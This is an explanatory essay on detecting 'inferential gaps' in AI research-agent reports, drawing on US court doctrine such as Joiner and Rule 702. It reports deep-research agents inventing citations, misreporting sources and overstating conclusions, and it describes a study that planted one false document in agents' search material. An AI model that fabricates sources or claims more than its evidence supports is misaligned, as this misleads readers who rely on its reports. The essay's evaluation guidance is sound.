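# How to judge whether an AI report's conclusions follow from its sources

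## Real sources, unsupported conclusions

An inferential gap is the difference between what a report's sources establish and what its conclusion asserts. A writer can cite real documents, describe each one correctly and still reach a conclusion they don't support. Judges, journal referees and auditors have long had to look for this mistake in people's work. AI systems now make it too, in long reports with dozens of citations, and a reader who spot-checks a few of them may find nothing wrong.

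Most of these reports come from deep research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources, read them and write long reports with citations. They run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the loop common to products such as OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research and Perplexity. The agent splits the question into smaller queries, retrieves and reads pages, updates its working state, and repeats until it has enough for a report. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the main challenge is to reconcile many sources and combine them in a logically consistent way, which is harder than looking up single facts. Gaps between the sources and the report's conclusions arise at this stage.

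### An invented example: the four-day week

Suppose a manufacturer asks a deep research agent whether to move its staff to a four-day week. The agent's report concludes that a four-day week will raise manufacturing productivity by about 8%. The report, the manufacturer and the evidence are all invented for illustration. The report cites:

- 40 software firms that volunteered for a four-day week and reported, by their own count, 8% more output;
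- a trial of 200 nurses that measured only sick leave;
- a factory study that found no change in productivity.

A reader who opened all three studies would find that the report describes them accurately, down to the number of nurses, but the report's conclusion does not follow from them.

### Three other faults

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) point out in *Fabricated citations* that each reference implies both that a source exists and that it supports the claim. Either implication can be false, and the source itself can be wrong.

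If nobody had ever run the nurse trial, the report would contain an invented source. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents, mostly from 2025. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses led to no working page and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, so they had probably never existed. Invented sources also appear in published research. Topaz's group found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Invented sources are the easiest fault to catch, because a program can do much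 of the checking. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%.

A misreported source is real, but the report describes it wrongly. The four-day-week report for the manufacturer would have this fault if it described the nurse trial as having measured output. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) fetched the pages that 14 models cited and used an AI judge to compare each claim with its page. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the claims passed the factual check. Some of the failed claims may be supported by their pages, since a claim also failed when the judge was uncertain. Even so, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

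The source can also be wrong. If the software firms had miscounted and the study had published the bad figure, an accurate report would repeat the error. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a single false but credible-looking document to the material that research agents could find. The share of reports endorsing the false conclusion rose from 0% to an average of 54.7%. The researchers had kept only documents that five models with web search had each identified as misleading, and three of those five also powered agents in the experiment. Models that could spot the falsehood when asked to check it still adopted it during a long investigation. Comparing a claim with its cited page doesn't catch this kind of error. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object that such checks treat support from a text as support from scientific consensus, even though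 the text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

The four-day-week report has none of these faults. Its sources exist, it describes them correctly, and nothing suggests that their results are wrong. An evaluator could pass the report on all three checks even though it gives the manufacturer a bad reason to reorganize a factory.

### Each gap is a missing premise

An argument has a gap when it depends on a premise that the writer has neither stated nor supported. The argument in the four-day-week report depends on at least five such premises.

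| Gap | Where it arises | Premise the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong population | The evidence for a gain comes from software firms; the conclusion is about manufacturing | A shorter week affects output in a factory as it does in a software firm |
| Wrong outcome | The nurse trial measured sick leave; the conclusion is about productivity | Sick leave tracks productivity closely enough to stand in for it |
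| Self-selection | The software firms volunteered, and counted their own output | Firms that did not volunteer would gain as much, and the volunteers counted correctly |
| Contrary evidence given no weight | The factory study appears in the report but has no effect on its conclusion | The factory study has some defect that justifies setting it aside |
| Too much certainty | The conclusion is that productivity "will" rise, by "about 8%" | The evidence rules out a zero effect and fixes the size of the gain |

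Writing the premises out makes them much easier to argue about. The first, for example, needs evidence, because a software firm can cancel meetings and lose little, while a production line that makes a fixed number of parts per hour will make fewer parts in fewer hours unless the manager changes something else. The premise might hold for some factories, but the report doesn't try to show that it does.

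The software figure also measures the wrong outcome. The firms reported 8% more *output*, but the conclusion is about *productivity*. If their staff worked four days of the usual length, hours fell by a fifth and output per hour rose by 35% (1.08 ÷ 0.8 = 1.35). If the staff fitted their old hours into four days, output per hour rose by 8%. The 8% figure supports either of these very different claims, and the report's author picked one without looking at the hours.

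The factory study matters most because it is the only one that examines both the right population and the right outcome. There may be good reasons to discount it, for example if it lasted only three weeks or covered a single plant. A careful author would give such a reason or weaken the conclusion to reflect the finding. Citing the study and then ignoring it is in one respect worse than leaving it out, because readers who see it cited will assume the author took it into account.

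Each missing premise an argument depends on also makes it less likely to hold. Suppose, generously, that each of the five has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the argument is more likely to fail than to succeed, even though each step can look reasonable by itself.

Nearly every useful conclusion goes somewhat beyond its evidence, and many missing premises are harmless. Nobody needs a separate study to apply a finding about 40 software firms in one city to similar firms in the next. The evaluator has to decide whether premises that a reasonable reader would grant are enough to connect the evidence to the conclusion. If they aren't, the writer can find evidence for the missing premise or claim less. In the example, the writer could claim less in one sentence by saying that volunteer software firms reported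 8% more output, that the only factory study found no change, and that a gain in manufacturing remains unproven.

This check can miss a one-sided search, because it compares the conclusion only with the sources the agent chose. If the agent had stopped searching before it reached the factory study, the report would have looked tidier and misled the manufacturer more. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents medical review questions and the same pool of studies in different orders. They scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side it favored. The average score of the studies the agents read shifted by about 0.24 depending on whether the supporting or the opposing studies came first. An evaluator needs the record of the search to see how such a difference arose, because the finished report doesn't show it.

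### True and still unsupported

A conclusion can be true even when its sources don't support it. If a large randomized trial next year found that a four-day week raises factory productivity by 8%, the report's conclusion would be right, but only by luck. Its argument would still be poor, because nothing in the three studies supports the claim. A conclusion can also follow sensibly from the best evidence available and later prove false.

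Because of this separation, an evaluator can find the gaps in the four-day-week report without knowing how a shorter week affects factories. The evaluator only needs to know what the studies measured, in whom, and what the conclusion asserts. Checking the conclusion against a known answer wouldn't show whether it follows from the sources, because a lucky guess would also pass. Open questions, the kind people most often put to a research agent, have no known answer to check against.

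### Rubrics and LLM judges

Looking for gaps by hand is slow. Huang and colleagues note that verifying a single claim in a technical report can take hours, and one report may contain hundreds of them. Researchers who compare many systems therefore rely on rubrics and LLM judges.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a text. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks that scores reports against criteria specific to each task and measures citation accuracy separately. A rubric can only catch problems its writers anticipated. The four-day-week report would pass a criterion such as "cites at least three relevant studies" but fail "the cited studies measure the outcome named in the conclusion".

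An LLM judge is a large language model that scores text, usually against a rubric. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), for instance, a single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the reports of 16 deep research agents. LLM judges are cheap and quick, but Onweller and colleagues cite research showing that they can favor an answer for its position in a comparison, for its length, or because the same model wrote it. Researchers usually compare a sample of the judge's scores with human scores before they trust the rest. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett used LLM judges in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) and found conclusions stronger than their evidence in reports from all seven systems they tested.

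### Why courts are a useful comparison

Courts have worked on the same problem for decades. In an American lawsuit over an illness, one side may hire a toxicologist who reads the published studies and concludes that a certain chemical caused it. The studies are real, and the toxicologist may describe them accurately. Before a jury hears the opinion, the judge must decide whether it is reliable enough, a task known as gatekeeping. The legal term for a gap between an expert's evidence and opinion, "analytical gap", comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997).

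Judges are rarely experts in the science they hear about in court. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), a handbook for judges, notes in its introduction that even statistics was unfamiliar to many of them until the current generation. In its note to the 2023 amendment of the rule on expert witnesses, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the committee behind the federal rules of evidence warns that jurors may lack the knowledge to tell whether an expert's conclusions go beyond what the expert's basis and method can support. The committee treats this as the reason for judges to screen expert testimony. Someone reading an AI report on an unfamiliar subject has the same difficulty.

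Judges have developed a way to examine specialist reasoning without redoing the specialist's work. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Judicature, 2024), the committee's reporter, who drafted the amendment, explains that the new wording directs courts to the opinion itself. If the opinion seems to go further than the method allows, the court should infer that the specialist misapplied the method. A judge can often see that an opinion goes too far by comparing it with the studies, as the manufacturer could with the four-day week.

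Two features of the American rule also apply well to reports. First, the party offering an opinion has to show that it is reliable, rather than the other side having to prove it wrong. Likewise, a report's author should give the reader the missing premise. Second, the rule distinguishes reliability from truth. The committee's note from 2000, also in the U.S. Code, adopts an appeal court's view that a party has to show the judge only that its expert's opinion is reliable, which is a lower standard than showing that it is correct.

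The comparison is imperfect because a court hears from an opposing party that has a strong motive to find the gap and often brings its own expert, while the reader of an AI report usually has no such opponent or expert to help. That help seems to matter even to specialists. When Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level researchers to check claims from AI reports in their own fields, the researchers judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI agents disputed the existing verdicts with evidence and the researchers ruled on the disputes. Some of that gain probably came from using more capable agents in each round.

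## General Electric v. Joiner and the analytical gap test

For most of the twentieth century, American judges screened scientific testimony by asking whether scientists in the field accepted the method behind it. That test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court excluded lie-detector evidence because the technique lacked "general acceptance". In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was no longer the only test and told trial judges to assess reliability themselves.

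The plaintiffs in *Daubert* claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of epidemiological studies, which look at patterns of disease in human populations. The trial judge excluded the experts because scientists did not generally accept these methods for establishing a cause. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the current edition of the handbook for federal judges, a judge under *Frye* could more or less count how many scientists accepted a method. After *Daubert*, the judge has to understand the science well enough to assess it. Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in a separate opinion that this would make judges "amateur scientists".

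The Court suggested that judges consider whether the expert's technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use, and how widely specialists accept it. These factors suit a technique that a laboratory repeats many times, such as a blood test. They are less useful for judging an expert who draws a conclusion from twenty studies. All twenty may have passed peer review, and reading the literature is a very widely accepted method, so the expert could do well on most of the factors and still conclude more than the studies support.

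*Daubert* requires evidence to be sound and also to "fit", which means it must bear on the question in dispute. The law professor Margaret Berger's *The Supreme Court's Trilogy on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* traces the term to *United States v. Downing* (1985). The defense there offered an expert on what makes eyewitnesses unreliable, such as the difficulty of identifying someone of another race. The trial court excluded the expert because those factors were absent from the case, so the research didn't apply to these witnesses even if it was excellent.

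The Court illustrated fit with the phases of the moon. Knowing the moon's phase can help show whether a certain night was dark, if darkness matters to the case. But unless there are good grounds for linking the moon to behavior, equally accurate evidence that the moon was full doesn't help show that someone was likely to act irrationally that night.

Judges were to focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate". Qualified experts often disagree, and choosing between them is the jury's job. But an expert can use a respectable method and then state a conclusion that it can't support, and a judge who may look only at the method can't exclude that conclusion.

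### The electrician and the mice

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner had worked since 1973 as an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia. He repaired transformers filled with an oil-based coolant, often with his hands and arms in the fluid, which sometimes splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals that Congress had largely banned five years earlier. In 1991, when Joiner was 37, doctors diagnosed him with small-cell lung cancer.

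Joiner had smoked for about eight years, both his parents had smoked, and there was lung cancer in the family. He therefore claimed that PCBs had "promoted" his cancer, not that they were its only cause, and that without them it would have developed many years later or not at all. He sued Monsanto, which had made PCBs, and General Electric and Westinghouse, which had made transformers and coolant.

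Two doctors testified for Joiner. Arnold Schecter thought it more likely than not that smoking and PCBs were both linked to the cancer. Daniel Teitelbaum said that the materials Joiner worked with had caused it or contributed significantly. The trial judge accepted both men as experts but excluded their opinions as no better than "subjective belief or unsupported speculation". Joiner's case failed without them.

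Part of the experts' evidence came from mice. Researchers had injected infant mice with massive, highly concentrated doses of PCBs, and the mice had developed tumors called alveologenic adenomas. From this the experts concluded that PCBs had contributed to Joiner's cancer. Their argument needed at least four further premises:

- adults respond to PCBs as infants do;
- people respond as mice do;
- a splash of fluid with at most about 500 parts per million of PCBs acts like a concentrated injection;
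- a chemical that produces one kind of tumor also promotes a different kind.

No study had shown that PCBs cause cancer in adult mice, and one of the experts admitted that none had shown it in any other species.

Toxicologists often reason from animals to people, and can have good grounds for it. Joiner's lawyers could have tried to show, for example, that the effect persisted at lower doses. Instead, they argued as if the only question were whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion. The Court replied that the question was whether these studies supported these opinions. A general defense of a type of evidence doesn't fill a gap in a particular argument. Likewise, a weak inference in an AI report isn't justified just because its sources are randomized trials.

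### The four studies of people

The experts also relied on four epidemiological studies to support the claim that PCBs promote lung cancer in people. Each study required a different additional premise to support that claim. In the table, a "significant" increase is statistically significant, meaning it is too large for chance alone to be a likely explanation.

| Study | What the researchers found | Premise the experts needed |
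|---|---|---|
| Workers exposed to PCBs at an Italian capacitor plant (1987) | More lung cancer deaths than expected, but apparently no grounds for linking them to exposure at the plant | PCBs caused the extra deaths, although the researchers saw no grounds for a link |
| Workers at Monsanto's PCB plant in Illinois (1979, unpublished) | Somewhat more lung cancer deaths than expected; the increase was not significant | The increase was real and came from PCBs |
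| Norwegian cable workers exposed to a mineral oil (1988) | A significant increase in lung cancer deaths; no mention of PCBs | A finding about that oil also holds for PCBs |
| People in Japan exposed to PCBs (1987) | A significant increase in lung cancer deaths among people who had also swallowed toxic rice oil and met other possible carcinogens | PCBs, and not the other substances, caused the increase |

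The Norwegian study, however good it may be, does not fit Joiner's case, because the researchers expressly limited their finding to the mineral oil in question. The Japanese study comes closest to what Joiner needed, because it found a significant increase in lung cancer among people exposed to PCBs. To rely on it, an expert would have had to separate the effect of the PCBs from that of everything else, perhaps by comparing people with higher and lower PCB exposure.

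The Court's treatment of the Italian study is less convincing. It reasoned that because the researchers were unwilling to blame PCBs, their study didn't support an expert who did. But authors are sometimes more cautious than their data require, and another scientist can soundly draw a conclusion they didn't. It would be better to require an expert who relies on a study for a link its authors rejected to explain why they were wrong. Joiner's side seems never to have given the Court such an explanation.

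### Conclusions and methods

Joiner's lawyers argued that the trial judge had violated *Daubert* by disagreeing with what the experts concluded from the studies. They said she hadn't found fault with reading studies as a method.

The U.S. Supreme Court answered that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another". Experts may extrapolate from data, and commonly do. But a judge need not admit an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's word, which the Court called *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it"). A judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

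Every method limits what its results can show. Mouse experiments at one enormous dose can show that the dose causes tumors in mice, but it takes further evidence to show what a small dose does to a man. A judge therefore has to look at an expert's conclusion to tell whether it goes beyond what the method can show.

Judge Stanley Birch, concurring in the 1996 appeals court ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in *Joiner*, thought that the jury should decide whether an expert's conclusions follow from the stated premises. After *Joiner*, a trial judge may decide that the gap between them is too wide and keep the opinion from the jury.

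In *Joiner*, the Court did not define how large a gap between data and opinion is acceptable. It asked only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion, meaning whether her ruling fell outside the range open to a reasonable judge. Because it did not hold that she had to exclude the experts, a different judge might have lawfully admitted them. Judges still disagree about how closely to examine an expert's reasoning.

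### Justice Stevens and the combined evidence

Justice Stevens was the only justice who did not join the part of the opinion that approved the exclusion. He agreed that each study was unpersuasive by itself, but objected that the experts had never claimed otherwise. They had used weight-of-the-evidence review, in which an expert surveys many studies and infers the best explanation of them taken together. The trial judge had only found each study insufficient on its own. Showing that each study is weak by itself does not address an expert's claim that the studies jointly support a conclusion.

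Stevens pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency uses the same method to assess cancer risks, and that the defendants' own experts had used it too. He distinguished this method from junk science, such as a phrenologist's prediction of a defendant's future violence from the shape of the skull. He thought an expert could reasonably infer from the studies of Italian and Monsanto workers, along with other studies, that PCBs promote lung cancer. Georgia law required Joiner to show only that PCBs had promoted his cancer, not that they were its sole cause. Stevens asked on what ground a judge could exclude a relevant conclusion that qualified experts had reached by an acceptable method. In his view, a judge who does so is judging the conclusion, however the judge describes the ruling.

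Simple statistics support part of this. Suppose two studies of equal size each find the same increase in deaths, 1.6 standard errors above zero. If PCBs were harmless, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time, so neither result is significant at the usual 5% cutoff. The pooled result is 1.6 × √2 ≈ 2.26 standard errors above zero. Chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 2% of the time, so the pooled result is significant. A judge who threw out both studies for lack of significance would have discarded good evidence. Like these hypothetical studies, the Italian and Monsanto studies both found more deaths than expected, and neither increase was significant.

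Pooling helps much less with other faults. If the workers in both studies smoked more than the general population, both would show extra lung cancer, and pooling them would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Studies with different faults can sometimes compensate for each other. An expert might have argued that the Japanese patients' extra deaths could have come from the rice oil, but that Monsanto's workers had swallowed no such oil and also seemed to die of lung cancer more often. That would be a reason to suspect the PCBs. The Norwegian study can't help in this way, however many other studies are added, because nobody had linked its oil to PCBs.

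The weakest point in *Joiner* is the Supreme Court's treatment of the studies as a group. The Court said that the trial judge could find them insufficient "individually or in combination", but it discussed them individually and gave no separate reason why the combination fell short.

The experts also described reasoning that nobody else could check. Teitelbaum said in his deposition that no single study answers a patient's question about risk, so he had to "put them all together in my mind" with everything he knew about the substance and the exposure. Doctors often reason well this way, but a second expert could put the same studies together and reach the opposite conclusion. Others can check a weight-of-the-evidence review only if the reviewer says what each study contributes and which other evidence makes up for its faults.

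### How much of the evidence the judge saw

Stevens also doubted that the courts had seen enough to judge. Judge Barkett (1996), in *Joiner v. General Electric Company*, had written for the appeals court that individual pieces of evidence can be inconclusive and still be "the building blocks of a perfectly reasonable conclusion". She counted studies by at least thirteen researchers in the experts' testimony, along with reports from the World Health Organization. The trial judge had discussed six studies, but had a full copy of only one and worked mostly from excerpts in the parties' briefs.

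Some of what she left out may have mattered, including Teitelbaum's testimony that the World Health Organization's cancer agency considered PCBs probably carcinogenic for humans. That bore directly on whether the results in mice applied to people, although several steps remained between cancer in general and small-cell lung cancer in one former smoker. The Supreme Court majority never mentioned this testimony.

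Judge Edward Smith, dissenting in the appeals court, put the responsibility for explaining the evidence on Joiner. He wrote that an expert may not overwhelm a court with studies and then leap to a conclusion. The expert has to show how each study is sound and how it fits the case, and the party offering the testimony should know its evidence well enough to point out the important parts. Smith quoted the moon example from *Daubert* in arguing against the mouse studies. He also used the phrase "analytical gap" more than a year before the Supreme Court did.

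Smith's rule is fair to a busy reader, and it suits AI reports because an AI can produce citations far faster than anyone can read them. But Barkett's complaint still limits what a reader may conclude. A reader who has checked six of thirteen sources can say that the report's author hasn't shown the link, but has to check the other seven before saying that the sources don't contain it.

Justice Breyer joined the majority and suggested in a separate opinion that judges should get help. He quoted a brief from the *New England Journal of Medicine* urging judges to appoint their own experts, whom scientific organizations could recommend.

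### A tire expert's unstated premise

*Daubert* and *Joiner* both concerned scientific evidence. Two years after *Joiner*, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's gatekeeping to every kind of expert, including those who rely on experience. A tire on the Carmichael family's minivan had blown out, and one passenger died in the accident that followed. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked at Michelin for ten years. He concluded that a defect in the tire had made the tread separate from the body.

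Carlson reasoned by elimination. Driving on an underinflated or overloaded tire can also loosen the tread. He said this abuse leaves four signs: extra wear on the tread's shoulder, a groove where the tire presses against the wheel, discolored sidewalls, and marks on the rim flange. If he found fewer than two of these signs, and no other, rarer cause, he blamed a defect. The Carmichaels' tire showed all four to a limited degree. It also had two badly repaired punctures, and parts of the tread had worn bald. Carlson decided that each sign was too slight to count.

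The Court found that his argument depended on an "implicit proposition": by looking at the tire and feeling it, he could tell that nobody had abused it, even though it bore some of the marks of abuse. This was the missing premise, and Carlson's own testimony gave reasons to doubt it:

- He couldn't say from the wear whether the tire had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000, yet he attached importance to tiny differences in wear between one part of the tread and another.
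- To interpret an abnormal groove he would ideally have looked at many similar tires, and he hadn't.
- His earlier signed report had ruled out abuse for a different reason, that the rim flange marks looked normal, and didn't mention the test of two signs out of four.

The family's lawyers replied that other tire experts also inspect tires by sight and touch, and the Court accepted that. As with the mouse studies, the general method wasn't in question. The judge had to decide whether it could show what had happened to this particular tire.

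In *Kumho*, the Court also told judges to apply the *Daubert* factors flexibly. A judge might ask a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart whether others in the trade would accept the way the tester prepared, but would probably not ask for a published error rate. The Court did insist that experts bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as in their ordinary work. It noted that no one had argued Carlson would have relied on the same grounds to tell Michelin that a similar tire was defective.

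Berger traces the standard of rigor to *Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy*. A heavy smoker with serious heart disease kept smoking while wearing a nicotine patch and had a heart attack on the third day. A distinguished cardiologist blamed the patch. Judge Richard Posner agreed that nicotine might damage arteries over many years, but said three days could make no real difference to that process. The cardiologist needed to explain how a brief overdose could set off a heart attack, but he gave no explanation and cited no study. Posner thought his opinion was worth considering as a conjecture, and it may even have been right, but the cardiologist's eminence was not evidence for it.

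### Rule 702

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 turns these decisions into a written test. Under the current text in the U.S. Code, a qualified expert may testify if the party offering the testimony shows that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
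- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable use of those methods on the facts at hand.

Fit belongs under Rule 702(a). The analytical gap falls mainly under 702(d), although an expert with far too little evidence will also fail 702(b). Federal rulemakers have since proposed applying the same requirements to machine output.

The original 1975 rule required only a qualified expert whose knowledge would assist the court. The 2000 amendment added the requirements about data, methods and application. In a note to the amendment, the rules committee listed further signs of unreliability that courts had found useful. Citing *Joiner*, it included cases where the expert has "unjustifiably extrapolated from an accepted premise to an unfounded conclusion". Another sign is a failure to deal with obvious alternative explanations. Experts who rely on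 experience must explain how it leads to their conclusion. The committee also quoted an appeals court's view that a single unreliable step makes the whole testimony inadmissible, which is a strict standard for a long argument. It added, though, that courts applying *Daubert* had rarely rejected experts.

Many judges kept admitting experts whose data were thin or whose methods didn't support their conclusions. They left these faults for the jury to consider in deciding how much weight to give the testimony, though the rule requires judges to consider them in deciding whether it is admissible. The National Academies partly blamed *Daubert*, in which the Court had recommended cross-examination as the remedy for "shaky but admissible evidence". Some judges took this to mean that they should admit shaky opinions.

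The 2023 amendment put the burden of proof into the text of the rule. In its note, the committee called the lenient rulings incorrect but left some questions to the jury. For example, if an expert has a sufficient basis but hasn't read every study, the omission affects only the weight of the testimony. The amendment also reworded (d), which now requires that the expert's *opinion* reflect a reliable application of the methods, rather than that the expert has "reliably applied" them.

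### Forensic experts who were too certain

The new wording of (d) began with a complaint about forensic methods such as matching bullets, shoeprints and tool marks. Daniel Capra, the reporter who drafted the amendment, writes in Judicature that the co-chair of a White House science project called him about it in 2016. The committee held a symposium the next year. Capra left convinced that nearly all forensic disciplines depend on an examiner's subjective judgment, that their premises are untested and their error rates unknown, and that examiners routinely claimed more certainty than this allows. In one case, a ballistics expert said he was 100% certain of a match. In another, an appeals court saw nothing wrong with testimony that a method for identifying footwear impressions had an error rate of zero.

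These claims have the same kind of gap as the one in *Joiner*. An examiner can accurately report that the marks on two bullets look alike. To conclude that one gun certainly fired both, the examiner also needs to know how often bullets from different guns look just as similar, and in many cases nobody has measured that rate.

Capra prepared a digest of case law in which a forensic expert had overstated the evidence in about 25% of reported federal criminal cases. Reported cases aren't a random sample of trials, so the true rate could be higher or lower. But experts have a reason to overstate. Capra quotes Judge Lewis Kaplan on a survey in which 84% of lawyers said that how firmly an expert supported their side was important when choosing one.

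Capra first drafted a fifth requirement, that the witness "does not overstate" what the methods can reasonably show. The Justice Department opposed it, saying its own guidelines for forensic witnesses would deal with the problem. Capra objected that nobody could enforce those guidelines in court, that they didn't bind state experts, and that a later administration could drop them. Other committee members worried that lawyers would fight over every word, and that a judge might have to rule, for example, on whether an expert could say a driver "definitely" caused an accident by leaving his lane. The committee compromised by rewording (d).

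In the accompanying note, the committee tells forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and asks judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. It also tried to prevent the quarrels over wording that its members had feared, by explaining that a judge need not "nitpick" an opinion in search of perfect expression, but may not admit claims that the expert's basis and method don't support. By that standard, a reader of the four-day-week report could accept "about 8%" if the firms' average had been 7.6%, but should still object to applying the firms' figure to factories.

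## Davis v. Lockheed Martin and the unexplained literature review

In *Joiner*, the Supreme Court left open how an expert should combine many studies when none of them is conclusive. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, answered part of that question on July 28, 2026, in *Davis v. Lockheed Martin Corporation*. Judge Brasher (2026) wrote for all three judges on the panel that the expert has to explain how he weighed the studies. The same court had earlier ruled for Robert Joiner, and the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in *Joiner*.

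The case concerned a Lockheed Martin weapons plant in Orlando. Workers, neighbors and their relatives claimed that five industrial solvents (TCE, PCE, toluene, xylene and styrene) had escaped from the plant and caused multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and other neurological diseases. Michael Davis sued over the death of his wife, Carol, who had worked at the plant and developed multiple sclerosis.

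Before arguing about any particular patient, the plaintiffs had to prove "general causation", meaning that these solvents can cause these diseases. They relied on two experts, Ronald Kendall and the neurologist Daniel Kantor. In December 2023 the trial judge excluded both. That left the plaintiffs with no evidence of general causation, so he ruled for Lockheed without a trial, and the appeals court upheld his decision.

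### How a weight-of-the-evidence review works

Kantor said he had used weight-of-the-evidence review, the method Justice Stevens defended in *Joiner*. Chief Judge Lynch (2011), in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group, Inc*, took from a philosopher's testimony an account of the method in six steps:

1. Find an association between an exposure and a disease, such as a higher rate of the disease among people exposed to a chemical.
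2. List the plausible explanations.
3. Rank them.
4. Look for further evidence that would separate the stronger explanations from the weaker ones.
5. Take all the relevant evidence into account.
6. Use professional judgment to decide which explanation is best.

Suppose house painters develop multiple sclerosis more often than office workers do. Solvents in the paint might be the cause, but so might smoking, if painters smoke more. A reviewer could look for a study of painters who never smoked. If those painters also develop the disease more often than office workers, smoking becomes a less plausible explanation. No formula produces the final answer, and two careful scientists can follow all six steps and still disagree.

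Reviewers often use the Bradford Hill factors to judge whether an association is causal. The factors are named after the British statistician who proposed them in a lecture. Hill (1965) took many of his examples in *The Environment and Disease* from smoking and factory work.

| Factor | What the reviewer asks | An example from Hill's lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers |
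| Replication | Have other researchers found the association, in other places and by other methods? | 36 separate inquiries linked smoking to lung cancer |
| Specificity | Does the association involve only certain people and diseases? | Welsh nickel refiners had extra cancers of the lung and nose, all among workers in the chemical processes |
| Timing | Did the exposure come first? | A job might promote tuberculosis, or people prone to tuberculosis might choose the job |
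| Dose-response | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Lung cancer deaths rose with the number of cigarettes smoked per day |
| Biological plausibility | Does biology suggest a mechanism? | Nobody could explain the scrotal cancer that Percivall Pott noticed in chimney sweeps, but he was right about its cause |
| Consistency with other knowledge | Does a causal link fit the other facts about the disease? | Lung cancer had become more common as smoking had |
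| Cessation of exposure | Does the disease become rarer when exposure stops? | A workshop reduces its dust, or people give up cigarettes |
| Alternative explanations | Could something else account for the association? | Diet or lack of exercise might help explain smokers' extra deaths from heart disease |

The table follows the Eleventh Circuit's list, which has alternative explanations where Hill's list had analogy. By analogy with thalidomide, for example, Hill would have accepted slighter evidence against another drug taken in pregnancy. He thought all nine of his factors help to answer whether something else could explain the facts.

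He also warned against turning the factors into rules, since none is required and none can settle whether one thing causes another. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* (2004) criticizes teachers for presenting them as a checklist without a method for deciding when a factor is satisfied or what conclusion the satisfied factors support. An expert who writes "strength: satisfied" has stated a conclusion about strength without giving the reasons for it.

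### What Kantor left out

Kantor's first report concluded that the solvents, "both individually and in chemical mixtures", could cause the plaintiffs' diseases. When Lockheed's experts objected that he hadn't explained his method, he added some detail in a rebuttal. Brasher found that the explanation was still incomplete:

- Kantor disclosed some of his search terms but not all of them, so nobody could repeat the search or see what it might have missed.
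- He named the studies that supported him but didn't say how he had sorted them. A large study that measured exposure usually deserves more weight than a small one that relied on patients' memories.
- He didn't rank rival explanations or describe any evidence he had sought to choose between them.
- He gave examples of "some of the factors" he had used to assess studies, without listing the rest or saying how much each one counted.

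His analysis of the Bradford Hill factors was a single sentence listing results, such as that the association was "strong" and that exposure came before the diagnosis. It covered one study of Parkinson's disease, although he relied on many studies of two diseases. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that researchers apply the factors to single studies as well as to bodies of evidence. But a strong association in one study of Parkinson's disease doesn't show that the other studies agreed with it, and it has no bearing on multiple sclerosis.

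In *Henderson v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2023), a companion case decided in the same appeal, the trial judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained why more is required. Quoting an earlier ruling, he wrote that because the method involves so much judgment, "it is crucial that the expert describe each step in the process". Anyone with the same ten numbers can redo an average, but nobody can redo an expert's weighing of ten studies from the name of the method alone, because the name leaves nearly every choice open. A method that depends more on judgment therefore requires its user to write down more of the steps.

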